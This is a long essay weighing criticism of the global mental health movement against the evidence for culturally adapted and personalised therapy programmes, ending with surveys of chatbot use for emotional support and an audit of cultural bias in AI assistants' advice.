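In September 2007 the medical journal *The Lancet* published the series of articles that launched the movement. Derek Summerfield, a London psychiatrist who had worked with people affected by war in Zimbabwe and Nicaragua, became its best-known critic. *How scientifically valid is the knowledge base of global mental health?* (Summerfield, 2008) picks out three claims from the series: that mental disorders make up a substantial but largely hidden share of the world's disease, that up to 30% of people develop one every year, and that strong evidence supports expanding services worldwide.

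WHO started its Mental Health Gap Action Programme in 2008. The founding document cited a survey in which about 80% of people with serious disorders in poorer countries had received no treatment in the past year, compared with 35% to 50% in rich countries. WHO issued treatment guidelines in 2010 and has since based training materials and a smartphone app on them, according to *Strategic universality in the making of global guidelines for mental health*.

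Poorer countries have few psychiatrists, so the movement relies on general health workers and lay people. The Indian psychiatrist Vikram Patel, one of its leaders, counts the evidence that these workers can deliver treatment among four events that shaped the field (Patel, 2012, in *Global Mental Health*). The grandmothers in Harare and the helpers who phoned Step-by-Step users in Lebanon are examples of this approach.

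In 2011 the movement's leaders published research priorities based on a poll of an expert panel. Somatosphere's *Global Mental Health and its Discontents* (2012) reports that critics at a 2012 meeting in Montreal questioned who had sat on the panel. Patel replied that the process was among the most transparent of its kind and had included researchers from poorer countries. The complaint has persisted, and *…pretty much all white, and most of them are psychiatrists and men* (2025), a study of who has influence in the field, found that the field's theories and leadership had come mainly from academic psychiatrists.

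### The argument

Besides Summerfield, the main critics are the American journalist Ethan Watters, the researcher China Mills and the psychiatrist Suman Fernando. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Western psychiatric diagnoses are products of Western culture.
2. Exporting them teaches people a Western way of being a person.
3. This displaces local ways of explaining and healing distress.
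4. It also turns the effects of poverty and violence into private illness.
5. Expanding these services therefore does harm.

Summerfield described the two main diagnostic manuals as Western cultural documents, and called it medical imperialism to "teach" Africans and Asians about mental health. Watters (2010), in *The Americanization of Mental Illness*, suggested that Americans might be "homogenizing the way the world goes mad". Mills and Fernando (2014), in *Globalising Mental Health or Pathologising the Global South?*, compared the global mental health movement to colonial governments that outlawed indigenous healing.

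### Are the diagnoses Western?

Committees of mostly Western psychiatrists did write the diagnostic manuals, and the lists of disorders in them change. American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness in the 1970s and added post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 1980. But a category developed in one place can be useful in another. The German psychiatrist Michael Huppertz, who supports a project in Côte d'Ivoire, accuses the critics of confusing where an idea came from with whether it is valid (Huppertz, in *A response to criticism of the global mental health movement*).

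One of Summerfield's own examples shows how this might work. *Afterword* (Summerfield, 2012) attacks a study that applied the American criteria for major depression to poor farmers and housewives in Ethiopia. Between 18 and 62 months later, 26% of those who had met the criteria still did, and persistent depression was associated with more disability and higher mortality. Summerfield answers that some of these people probably had undiagnosed physical illnesses, or spiritual or practical troubles. That may well be right, but the foreign criteria had still picked out people in serious difficulty. They were a poor guide to how to help them, and by Summerfield's account the researchers offered only antidepressants, which many people did not take.

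Summerfield also uses the economist Amartya Sen's comparison of two Indian states. People in Kerala reported the most illness in the country, while people in much poorer Bihar reported the least. Summerfield takes this as a sign that only people free from hunger can worry about their health as a separate matter. But Sen was warning that self-reported illness can be very misleading, since people in Bihar died much younger. Likewise, a village with no reported depression might have very little of it, or its people might have no one to tell.

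Summerfield accepts that research on severe disorders such as psychosis is better founded. He objects mainly to research on the "common mental disorders", depression and anxiety, and would discard most of WHO's work on them. Digital programmes mostly treat these disorders, so his argument applies more to them than to hospitals.

### A Western way of being a person

Summerfield thinks every system of healing assumes some idea of what a person is, and that the current Western idea is of an unusually fragile one. His best case comes from the anthropologist Vieda Skultans, who studied Latvia after the end of Soviet rule. Latvians had complained of *nervi* (nerves), which prompted doctors to listen to a life story that often included criticism of society. Then the international diagnostic manual was translated into Latvian, and drug companies held conferences to teach doctors about depression.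 Doctors passed the new language on to patients, who began to hold themselves responsible for their circumstances just as the economy became less secure.

Skultans linked the patients' self-blame to the values of the new capitalist economy. Latvians could have learned those values at work or from television, with the diagnosis only supplying a name. It is also hard to attribute such changes to CBT apps. The apps teach a Western way of dealing with one's own thoughts, but most of the Syrians who were given Step-by-Step in Germany stopped using it. The young Albanian speakers in Switzerland who talked about stress instead of fate presumably learned to do so by growing up there. Exported therapy is probably a small part of what changes people's ideas of themselves, though it may matter more where doctors or governments back it.

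### Trauma counselling after the tsunami

*Crazy Like Us* (Watters, 2010) describes how foreign therapists flew to Sri Lanka expecting an epidemic of PTSD after the tsunami of December 2004, which killed about 30,000 people there. *Bread and Shelter, Yes. Psychiatrists, No* (Satel, 2005) quotes one psychologist's warning that "the longer we wait, the more danger". Sri Lankan health officials discouraged agencies from sending counsellors, and CBS News reported that the Sri Lankan psychiatrist Ganesan did the same.

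The counsellors came anyway and diagnosed PTSD in 14% to 39% of children, using a checklist designed and tested in North America, according to York University's *Culture and PTSD* (2011). One counsellor told radio listeners that children who seemed more eager to return to school than to talk about the tsunami were "clearly in denial", as *Trauma Culture and PTSD* recounts.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by an American psychiatrist, quotes Watters's account of Sri Lankan villagers' own ways of handling terror after years of civil war. Villagers believed that a frightened person could fall under the "gaze of the wild", the stare of a spirit, and treated this with a cleansing ritual of up to 30 hours. They also thought that talking about violence was dangerous in itself, and they spoke of torture with a word that also meant a child's mischief. Some feared that the foreigners' insistence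 on open talk about violence would strengthen local troublemakers, who broke this taboo on purpose.

The counsellors knew none of this and may have done harm. Watters cites research in which a single session of "debriefing" soon after a disaster made trauma worse. But that research found the same effect in Western countries, so the main fault may have been the treatment itself rather than its foreign origin. The reviewer also objects that Watters hardly tried to show that the traditional methods worked as well as Western ones.

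Gaithri Fernando, a psychologist born in Sri Lanka who was visiting when the tsunami struck, gives a more useful account of what the counsellors missed. She saw the same reactions as in Western survivors, including horror, numbness, guilt and reliving the event. But in her earlier clinical research there, most people who sought mental-health treatment wanted a job or other material help more than relief from symptoms. They worried more about isolation and failing in their family roles than about flashbacks. Someone using a checklist could have recorded their symptoms correctly and still offered the wrong help.

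### Is there evidence of displacement?

The Sri Lankan story doesn't show that villagers gave up their rituals or their careful words once the therapists had left. The best figures for that kind of change are from Hong Kong and appear in Watters's article. In the early 1990s the psychiatrist Sing Lee saw two or three patients with anorexia a year, and most complained of bloated stomachs rather than a fear of getting fat. In November 1994 a schoolgirl with anorexia collapsed and died on a busy street, and reporters explained the illness with passages copied from American manuals. By the end of the decade Lee was seeing two or three new patients a month. By 2007 about 90% of his anorexia patients said they were afraid of being fat.

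If Watters is right, an imported explanation changed the symptoms themselves. But families may instead have learned that a daughter who would not eat needed a doctor. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer adds that rising body weight may have led more people to diet. One psychiatrist's caseload isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Watters also mentions surveys in which people in various cultures have become more likely to attribute mental illness to brain chemistry or genes. This is evidence from whole populations, but people can adopt a new explanation without dropping the old one. Kleinman's patient in Boston, for example, took antidepressants and thought they might be working against "wind".

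The displacement of traditional healing is clearest where a state has used force, a power no app has. Mills and Fernando describe how British and French colonial psychiatry suppressed indigenous ways of relieving suffering, and say that the Indian government is increasingly outlawing traditional healing.

Where psychiatric services are scarce, healers have kept most of their patients. Côte d'Ivoire has about 30 practising psychiatrists, and all but five work in Abidjan, its largest city. In an area around the city of Bouaké, Huppertz and Ivorian colleagues found 541 prayer camps, village communities whose spiritual leaders treat mental illness with prayer and fasting. About 60% were evangelical Christian. Many camps follow a movement founded in the United States in the nineteenth century, so some of what Western psychiatry might displace there also came from America.

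Researchers could measure displacement by asking people what they call their troubles and whom they consult, before and after a new service arrives, and comparing their answers with those of people in districts still waiting for it. Watters, Summerfield, and Mills and Fernando cite no such study.

### Poverty and war as private illness

Summerfield describes Afghan refugees in Australia who called their state *mualagh*, a Dari word for floating or acute uncertainty. The government had yet to decide whether they could stay. In 2005 two organisations responded with a project called "No More Mualagh", which taught the refugees about depression and the safe use of antidepressants. Summerfield also quotes a *Lancet* article that attributed suicides among Indian farmers to debt, then argued for more mental-health services.

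There is good evidence that circumstances matter. Summerfield cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies with more than 67,000 participants, in which refugees' mental health depended most on their living conditions after displacement. He infers that most of their symptoms were normal reactions to those conditions. That doesn't quite follow, because bad conditions can cause real illness. People who develop asthma from damp housing, for example, need medical treatment as well as better housing.

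The critics also need to show that treatment replaces social change. Kirmayer and Pedersen (2014), in *Toward a New Architecture for Global Mental Health*, say only that it may, since treating inequality as a problem of delivering services suits some political interests. Huppertz replies that a sick person can't wait for political reform.

An app is more open to this charge than a human counsellor. The counsellors in Harare could refer the poorest clients to paid work, but Step-by-Step doesn't even teach problem-solving.

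### Does expanding services do harm?

The clearest evidence of harm concerns stigma. Watters describes an experiment by the psychologist Sheila Mehta in which volunteers gave mild electric shocks to a partner who made mistakes in a learning task. The partner, who was secretly working with Mehta, said he had had a mental illness. Volunteers raised the shocks faster if he blamed a biochemical disease than if he blamed childhood events. Surveys in Germany, Russia and Mongolia also linked biological explanations of schizophrenia with a wish to keep more distance from people who have it.

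This is a good reason not to export the slogan that mental illness is a brain disease. It is a weaker argument against CBT programmes, which mostly explain distress through thoughts and habits. The childhood-experience explanation, which made volunteers gentler, is also familiar in Western psychology.

Mills and Fernando point to WHO studies from the 1960s and 1970s, in which people diagnosed with schizophrenia did better in countries such as India and Nigeria than in the West. They concede that the methods were poor. Better outcomes in places with few services also would not show that adding services makes things worse. Indian researchers found that most of the seriously ill people who stayed at a healing temple in Tamil Nadu improved, largely without medication. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have recovered at home.

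The evidence against the charge includes trials in which people in Lebanon, Kenya and Zimbabwe improved with borrowed techniques, and requests for help from local people. Requests are hard to interpret, because a project can create its own demand. Summerfield cites a team that went to Kashmir after the 2005 earthquake. Some local health workers said they had seen no mental-health problems there, but after the team interviewed them, some decided that they had symptoms themselves and requested help. They may have recognised a real problem or learned what the visitors were looking for. Requests made before a programme exists are more convincing, as when local representatives in Mbare asked for the service that became the Friendship Bench.

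### Chained patients and milder troubles

In 2014 Patel accused such critics of "the most virulent brand of cultural relativism" and compared them to colonial officials who had denied mental health care to "natives". An editorial from the same year, *Global mental health and development*, called the charge of cultural imperialism a "gross and puzzling misreading" of the movement.

Patel's reply works against anyone who would leave a psychotic person untreated out of respect for local custom, but these critics mostly don't propose that. Watters says nobody should withhold drugs that relieve suffering. Mills and Fernando warn against idealising religious healing, since some healing centres abuse the people they hold. They also recognise a wish, "even a demand", in poorer countries for more to be done, and they want people there to own and run whatever develops.

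Kirmayer and Pedersen think the two sides often have different patients in mind. Many supporters of the movement picture someone with psychosis who is kept in chains, while some critics picture someone whose sadness is close to the ordinary troubles of life. For milder cases, Kirmayer and Pedersen would avoid medication and prefer social support and ways of coping that build on people's own skills and local resources. They also want knowledge to flow both ways, with researchers studying the costs and benefits of indigenous healing as well as testing Western treatments.

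The project Huppertz supports in Côte d'Ivoire put a version of this into practice. In 2023 psychiatrists, nurses and social workers spent six months visiting ten prayer camps, where the spiritual leaders kept praying with patients while the team provided medication and counselling. The number of chained patients fell from 21 in March to none in September. Of the 100 patients treated, 35 left the camps in what staff and camp managers considered good health, and the project judged another 55 much improved. The camp leaders said this was partly because the medication helped their prayers reach the patients better.

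Huppertz calls these results case reports, and there was no comparison group. His foundation also helps to pay for the project. Still, almost anyone would agree that a person who spent seven years in chains and now walks about freely has benefited. The project provides much weaker support for sending a self-help course to people with mild depression. Huppertz wants a higher threshold for diagnosis, to save resources for people with severe illness. He also cites a review of 32 studies from 20 countries, which found some evidence that traditional healers relieve mild depression and anxiety but little evidence that they change the course of severe illness. Healers may therefore be an alternative for the people most apps are meant for.

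### Scales that assume the answer

A critic who thinks the PHQ-9 depression scale measures the wrong thing will not be persuaded by a trial that lowered people's PHQ-9 scores. A larger trial with the same scale would only measure the same thing more precisely. A programme could even teach its users to describe themselves in the questionnaire's terms, which could change their answers more than it changed their lives.

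Some outcomes avoid this problem. The 2016 Friendship Bench trial found a large benefit on the Shona questionnaire, which was built from local patients' own complaints and so comes close to what Summerfield asks for, a measure that starts from local concepts. A strict critic might still object, because nurses and healers had picked out those patients as likely to have a mental disorder. The later Friendship Bench trial and the Step-by-Step trials in Germany and Sweden also measured local or self-named complaints, but found no reliable benefit.

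The critics need measures like these as much as the movement does, because if they reject every possible measure, they cannot show that expanding services does harm.

### From diagnoses to apps and data

Recent critics have turned to how programmes are spread. *Decolonizing mental health* (2025) criticises implementation science, the study of how to get tested treatments into routine use, for relying on standardisation, replication and performance figures, which often oversimplify life in poorer countries. It also borrows Mills's term "psychotropic citizenship" for a system in which people can get care only if they fit Western psychiatric norms.

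Digital programmes fit this description fairly well. The Lebanese trials used PHQ-9 scores to decide whom to admit, and a woman in North India with "tension" might not score high enough to enter a similar programme. Performance figures can also mislead, since a funder who looks only at an app's records will miss what people do away from it. But standard content keeps an app cheap and lets researchers test it, and a service with very little money has few other options.

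The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare the way companies take personal data to the colonial seizure of land, and call it "data colonialism". The comparison would fit a company that collected mood diaries in Kenya and used them to build a product that Kenyans could not afford. Better cultural adaptation would not prevent this, but community ownership of the data might.

### Does adaptation answer the charge?

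Summerfield thinks that even questionnaires adapted to local conditions usually fail, because they keep their Western template. The same could be said of an adapted course. In *Towards a more nuanced global mental health* (2014), White and Sashidharan complain that WHO's programme largely copies the services of rich countries and makes no room for different kinds of healing to coexist. Kirmayer and Pedersen mention the objection that work on cultural adaptation draws attention away from poverty and inequality.

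If an exported programme does harm, surface adaptation makes matters worse by getting more people to complete it. A critic would say that new pictures and actors improved only the presentation of an American insomnia course. They got more Black women to finish it, which is good only if the course is good for them.

Deep adaptation is harder to judge. The Albanian version of Step-by-Step starts from users' belief in fate and then questions it. A critic could fairly say that the researchers studied a local belief in order to talk people out of it. In their defence, Albanian speakers of different generations already disagree about enduring suffering, so the programme joins an existing argument rather than silencing one side. It would still be more honest to tell users at the start that the programme will question whether suffering has to be endured. Researchers could easily test whether telling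 them puts them off.

The charge has less force when local people set the aim. If the programme defines recovery as Rupa's neighbours do, it is not teaching her a foreign idea of recovery, even if the technique came from America. Community control goes further, because people can turn the programme down. Neither change raises anyone's wages, so the complaint about poverty remains.

The Lebanese read-through of Step-by-Step fell some way short of this. People in the groups could get parts of the programme changed, but anyone who preferred help with the rent could not choose that instead.

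## Fitting a programme to a group or to a person

Even when a community sets a programme's aims, some of its members will want something else. A developer can then choose a narrower group, such as Albanian speakers born in Switzerland, or ask each user what they want. Kreuter and McClure (2004), in *The Role of Culture in Health Communication*, call the first approach targeting, which means giving everyone in a chosen group the same version. Most of the adapted programmes in earlier sections work this way. Cultural tailoring means measuring each person's cultural values, such as how religious they are, and choosing material to match. Personalisation is broader and means fitting a programme to one person's answers or behaviour, whether or not these relate to culture.

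A targeted programme would give the exercise about shared household work to every woman in Rupa's district. A culturally tailored one would first ask Rupa how much the household matters to her. A personalised one might also shorten her sessions because she opens them only late at night.

Kreuter, Sugg-Skinner and colleagues (2005), in *Cultural tailoring for mammography and fruit and vegetable intake*, tested whether it helps to measure culture person by person. They randomly assigned 1,227 lower-income African American women to usual care or to one of three sets of health magazines. The first set drew on factors linked to each woman's health behaviour, the second on her religiosity, racial pride, attitude to time and sense of belonging to a group, and the third on both. After 18 months, 76% of the older women who got the combined magazines reported having had a mammogram, compared with about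 65% for either kind of tailoring alone and 55% for usual care.

The magazines for younger women promoted fruit and vegetables. Women who received the combined version again improved most, adding 0.96 servings a day, but those in usual care added 0.59, more than women who received either kind of tailoring alone (0.43 and 0.25). If both kinds of tailoring help, usual care should have come last, so chance probably played a large part in these results.

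### Averages and individuals

Targeting often relies on group averages, but inferring one person's traits from their group's average is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

Suppose two countries differ by 0.3 standard deviations in how much people put family duty before personal goals, and scores in each country form a bell curve of the same width. The curves overlap by 2Φ(−0.3/2), or about 88%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the other with probability Φ(0.3/√2), or about 58%, compared with 50% if the countries had the same average. The √2 appears because the difference between two random people's scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score.

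Suppose a programme has two versions, one for people above the midpoint between the two averages and one for people below it. A developer who assigns versions by country gives the right one to Φ(0.3/2), or 56%, of users.

| Difference between the averages | Overlap | Person from the higher country scores higher | Right version if assigned by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% | 66% |

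Errors accumulate when a developer combines several group averages into a profile of a typical user. If groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of five unrelated traits, the profile would be right on all five for about one user in 18.

Real differences between countries are mostly in this range. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 60 countries on 22 values and attitudes, using a survey of 86,272 people. The average difference between two countries was 0.39, and their answers overlapped by 84%. Countries still differed more than groups defined by religion, income, education, gender or age, so country was the most informative of these labels. It was very informative on a few subjects, such as abortion and homosexuality, where answers from Pakistan and the Netherlands overlapped by only 6%.

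The survey measured many of the values with a single question each. Careless or ambiguous answers widen the spread within each country, which makes countries look more alike than they are. Vas Taras and colleagues found a somewhat bigger gap between countries when they pooled 558 studies of cultural values. According to Shipman of North Carolina State University, they found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. If so, two countries picked at random would differ by a little under 0.6 on average, and a developer who judged users' values by country would still be wrong about nearly four users in ten.

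This arithmetic applies to traits that vary from person to person, but much of what adapters learn in interviews is common to almost the whole group. Nearly every Shona speaker knows the word *kufungisisa*, whether or not they think too much, so a developer can safely use it with everyone in Harare. But assuming that every user's trouble is thinking too much would be a guess about individuals, with the error rates above.

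### Gratitude and kindness across countries

A trait can differ between countries without affecting who benefits from an exercise, so researchers have to test benefits directly. The best evidence comes from short wellbeing exercises for the general public. Martinez, Vannoy and Lyubomirsky (2026), in *Self-Administered Positive Activity Interventions*, divide these into exercises directed at oneself, such as practising optimism, and those directed at others, such as kind acts.

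Gratitude exercises are the most widely tested. Choi, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures*, pooled results from 24,804 people in 28 countries and found a small average benefit (an effect size of 0.19). The benefit differed reliably between countries, but none of the features the researchers tested explained why. A developer bringing a gratitude exercise to a new country would therefore know that the benefit may differ there, but not whether it would be larger or smaller.

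*A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared six brief gratitude exercises with three control tasks among 10,696 people in 34 countries. Running one experiment avoided many of the problems of comparing separate trials. *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions* (Jones, 2026) describes the exercises. Sending a message to someone you are grateful to had the largest effect, and the popular exercise of listing five things you are grateful for had the smallest. The others included an unsent letter, a letter to God or a higher power, and Naikan, a Japanese practice of reflecting on what one has received and given.

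Straight afterwards, the gratitude groups were ahead by 0.37 on positive feelings, 0.24 on optimism and 0.12 on life satisfaction. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.10 to 0.19 between countries, depending on the outcome, and at most 0.08 between the six exercises, so the country mattered more than the choice of exercise. Even if the standard deviation between countries were only 0.10 for life satisfaction, the effect would range from about −0.08 to 0.32 across most countries. Coles and colleagues conclude that someone using these exercises in a randomly chosen country can expect more positive feelings but can't count on the other benefits.

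The effects were large in Mexico, small in Japan and almost absent in Norway, so the ranking of countries doesn't fit a simple division between East and West. Jones reports that strictness of social norms, acceptance of unequal power and religiosity influenced the size of the effect, but Coles and colleagues describe their analysis of such differences as exploratory.

An older experiment did find a clear contrast between the United States and South Korea. Layous, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Culture Matters When Designing a Successful Happiness-Increasing Activity*, randomly assigned 520 students in the two countries to spend six weeks writing weekly letters of gratitude, doing three kind acts a week or, for comparison, listing what they had done in the past day. Some students switched between letters and kind acts halfway through, which made no difference. The table gives the gain over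 the comparison group after six weeks, calculated from the published rates of change. One point is roughly one standard deviation.

| First exercise | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude letters | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Kind acts | 0.22 | 0.10 (not reliably different from the US) |

Layous and colleagues suggest that South Koreans felt indebted or guilty as well as grateful when they thought about what others had done for them. They offer this plausible explanation as a conjecture. Their statistical model also assumed that the comparison groups in the two countries changed at the same rate, so any other difference in the Korean students' experience over those weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the letters.

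The megastudy makes the indebtedness explanation harder to interpret, because Coles and colleagues counted greater feelings of indebtedness as an improvement. A person can feel pleasantly bound to someone who helped them or burdened by the debt, and a rating of indebtedness may not distinguish the two.

It is also unclear which group the "Americans" in the 2013 experiment represent, since only 11% of them were White and about 35% were Asian. When Layous and colleagues analysed the Asian students separately, those students followed the American pattern and not the Korean one. This suggests that the difference came from the country people live in rather than their ancestry. But *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Gratitude and Life Satisfaction* cites an earlier experiment in which Asian Americans gained less from gratitude exercises than Anglo-Americans did. The two results give developers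 conflicting guidance on what to offer a Korean American.

The reason people are given for doing an exercise may also matter. Shin, Layous and colleagues (*Good for self or good for others?*) had 541 people in the same two countries read an article about kindness before a one-week experiment, and varied how the article presented kindness. They report that the benefit of kindness in each country depended on this framing. This gives some support to Heim and Kohrt's idea of keeping an exercise and changing its explanation.

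None of these experiments compared a standard gratitude exercise with a locally designed one. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *AF002*, the call for collaborators on the gratitude project, invited researchers to design local versions alongside the standard ones, but the published results cover the six exercises above.

### Trials of personalised programmes

Personalising online programmes has brought only small gains so far, although asking each person what they need ought to work better than guessing from their country. *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs* (Schaeuffele, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) found 13 randomised trials that compared personalised and standard versions of an online programme. All used CBT and took place in Western countries. Only one found that personalisation reliably relieved symptoms.

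In that Swedish trial, 28 people with anxiety chose their modules, the order, and how often and by what channel a helper contacted them, while another 28 took the standard course. Anxiety fell more in the group that chose. But they chose much the same content as the standard course, so choosing may have helped more than how well the content fit them.

Other teams chose the modules for the user, by a fixed rule based on symptoms or by a clinician's judgement, and found no overall benefit. In one of these trials, also Swedish, 50% of the more severely depressed patients recovered with modules a clinician had selected, against 17.6% with the standard course. This is encouraging for people with complicated problems, but it comes from a subgroup of a trial with only 79 participants. Changing the look of a programme did not improve symptoms. Users who could customise their own character were no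 less depressed at the end, and success stories about someone of the user's own age and sex didn't help either.

Personal feedback kept more people in the course. In a German trial, 82.7% of people completed the programme when a human responded to what they had written, compared with 74.2% when the feedback was automated. In a Dutch trial, the figures were 26.9% and 15.5%. Symptoms did not improve reliably more in either group, the same pattern as with the insomnia course for Black women.

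Schaeuffele and colleagues warn that the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit. They cite a meta-analysis of nine studies of psychological therapy, mostly outside digital programmes, in which personalised versions did better than standard ones, with an effect size of 0.22. Detecting that takes about 330 people per group. Most of the 13 trials were much smaller, but the German one had more than 530 per group. It should have been able to detect an effect that size unless about two in five people were missing at the end. Personalised feedback probably adds less than 0.22 to an online course.

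The evidence for young people is more favourable. *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* reviews eight studies, and the personalised version did better in five. In two of those five, only some participants benefited, such as girls but not boys.

Matching can also mean helping people in the way they prefer. *Motive-Oriented, Personalized, Internet-Based Interventions for Depression* cites a meta-analysis in which people who got the type of therapy they preferred dropped out less and did better. Another meta-analysis found that people who resist being told what to do improved much more with a less directive therapist (effect size 0.79). Self-help courses give a lot of instructions, so how someone feels about being told what to do may be one of the more useful things to ask about.

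The gains may be small partly because a standard programme already suits many of its users. *Tailored and targeted health communication* (2003) concludes that an untailored message that happens to fit a person has similar effects to a tailored one. If so, personalisation can help only the people whom the standard version fits badly.

### Starting with a guess and correcting it

In their model of how wellbeing exercises work, Lyubomirsky and Layous treat culture as one feature of a person, alongside personality, and argue that the benefit of an exercise depends on how well it fits the person. A programme can therefore use what researchers know about a group as a first guess, and correct it using what the person says.

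Jiwon is an invented user who moved from Seoul to Los Angeles at nine and now works there as a nurse. She has signed up for a wellbeing app, and its developers want to know whether a gratitude letter would please her or make her feel indebted. They score this from 1 (pleased) to 7 (indebted). In this example, the average is 4.5 in South Korea and 3.5 in the United States. Jiwon belongs to both groups, so the app starts with an estimate of 4 for her.

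It then asks her three questions about thanking her parents and three about thanking friends. Her answers average 6 for parents and 2 for friends. If a person's answers vary around their own average as much as people in a country vary around the country's average, the best estimate after *n* answers is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way from the first guess to the average of those answers. After three answers it is three-quarters of the way, or 5.5 for her parents and 2.5 for her friends.

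The app therefore suggests a letter to a friend and, for her parents, a kind act such as driving her father to an appointment. Starting from the Korean average instead of the American one would have changed the estimate for her parents by a full point before she answered any questions, but by only a quarter of a point afterwards. A wrong first guess does little harm if the app asks a few questions and adjusts its estimate to the answers.

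Knowledge about the group was more useful for choosing the questions than for predicting the answers. A developer who had never read about gratitude and guilt in Korea might have asked Jiwon once how she felt about thanking people, got an answer of 4, and learned nothing. Using group knowledge to choose questions is close to how Kleinman and Benson want doctors to use an explanatory model.

Jiwon should also be able to overrule the suggestion. She may want to write to her mother, even though she knows it will make her cry, because she thinks a daughter ought to feel that debt. An app that steered her away from the letter to protect her mood would be deciding for her that the purpose of gratitude is to feel better.

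Kreuter's magazine study comes closest to testing this method. The researchers knew which group the women belonged to and then measured each woman's own values. The combined magazines did best on both outcomes, but no study arm received magazines written for African American women in general, so the study can't show how much the individual measurements added to a targeted version.

### What personalisation costs

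Users may give up at each question a programme asks. More than half the participants in the Albanian trial left during the starting questionnaires, and Jiwon had to answer six questions about a single exercise. A programme can make a first guess from the user's language setting without asking anything. It can also spread its questions over several weeks, or learn from conversation, as AI that adapts to its user might do. But most of the programmes that Schaeuffele and colleagues reviewed were personalised only at the start.

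The answers are also intimate. A service can offer someone a Turkish version knowing only that she reads Turkish, but to personalise it, the service may need to know whether she still prays, whether she resents her husband's mother and whether she has told anyone that she is gay. On a phone that a family shares, or in a country that punishes homosexuality, a record of her answers could do more harm than a badly fitting exercise. Schaeuffele and colleagues suggest that programmes could one day adjust themselves by continuously monitoring behaviour and bodily signals, but acknowledge that this would require secure systems that most research teams can't afford.

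Personalisation also turns what a community shares into private preferences. Kreuter and McClure describe culture as a shared system of meaning that changes over time, and object to treating it as a simple, fixed category. A slider from 1 to 7 for "importance of family" replaces the category with a number, but still leaves out the fact that the meaning is shared. Rupa's neighbours have a say in whether she has recovered, because recovery there means taking part in the work again, so she can't set it as a preference on her own phone. In programmes that Indigenous communities control, elders may decide which stories to use, and individual user profiles don't record that decision.

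Some users need the private choice because they disagree with the people around them. If Rupa's household is exhausting her, an exercise her neighbours endorse will send her back to it, and a question only she sees may be her one chance to say so.

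## How AI chatbots and assistants handle culture

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, software that learns to produce text from vast amounts of existing writing. People ask them about marriages, ageing parents and sleepless nights, although their makers did not design them as therapy. Any useful answer has to weigh what the person wants against what others expect of them.

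### How many people use them for emotional support

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025. Of these, 28.9% said they had used a chatbot for emotional support, which the paper described as managing stress, processing emotions or reflecting on one's life.

| Country | Respondents | Had used a chatbot for emotional support |
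|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 312 | 59.0% |
| Spain | 408 | 49.0% |
| United States | 585 | 31.5% |
| Italy | 678 | 29.2% |
| Germany | 782 | 24.6% |
| Netherlands | 936 | 20.8% |
| France | 940 | 20.2% |

The British figure is probably too high. Every country's sample contains between 184 and 200 users, which suggests that the researchers recruited until they had about 200 users and counted the non-users they found along the way. This gives a fair estimate only if the recruits resemble the population, and they came from an online survey panel. The British users were much younger, better educated and better off than the non-users, so a panel with many young professionals would raise the figure.

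The yes-or-no question may also have overcounted people everywhere. Of the 731 users asked to share their latest message seeking support, only 267 had written about their wellbeing or relationships. Another 158 had asked about work or general knowledge, 93 had asked about physical health, and the rest typed filler or declined.

About half the users said they turned to a chatbot for stress or anxiety, 30% for help with relationships and 18% for company when lonely. Many also said they were curious. Users most valued being able to get an answer at any hour, followed by the low cost and not being judged by a person.

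In one survey, users in Britain and the United States trusted chatbots more than users in continental Europe did. But after the researchers adjusted for age, social status, religion and similar differences, country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the remaining variation in attitudes. Religious users were more positive than non-religious ones, and which religion they followed made little difference. The survey covered only Western countries, so it provides no evidence about use in places like Zimbabwe or Lebanon.

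### Does their advice lean individualist?

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career six months after the wedding. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and parents who need help at home. Some versions were in English, others were in the language of one of nine other countries, and some added a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

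The audit, published in April 2026, reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the values of people in the ten countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the population's values.

These gaps depend on benchmarks from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and the benchmarks look wrong. Americans score as more traditional on divorce than Indians and far more traditional than South Koreans, and Germans score as more traditional on gender roles than Nigerians. The reason is that, in the survey's questionnaire, the question the audit uses for divorce asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and the one it uses for gender roles asks how much confidence people have in universities. The size of the gap and the Japanese exception are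 therefore not reliable.

The raw ratings don't depend on the benchmarks. When users wrote in English and named no country, the answers averaged 4.23, well on the individualist side of the midpoint of 3. When they named one of the other nine countries, the average fell to 3.71. Answers for Indian users averaged about 3, while those for every other country stayed at 3.5 or above. So the assistants adjusted to a stated nationality, mostly for India. However, the models that rated the answers also had the user's country as input, so some of the difference may come from bias in their ratings.

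It is also hard to say what a good answer would have been. Most of the people in the dilemmas say what they want. The married woman says she does not want to give up her career, and someone whose family forbids therapy says they need help. An answer that supports them would be rated individualist whether the assistant was applying a Western ideal or responding to what they said. If most people in the woman's country think wives should stay at home, advice on how to talk to her in-laws could help her, but the majority's opinion is a poor reason to tell her to resign.

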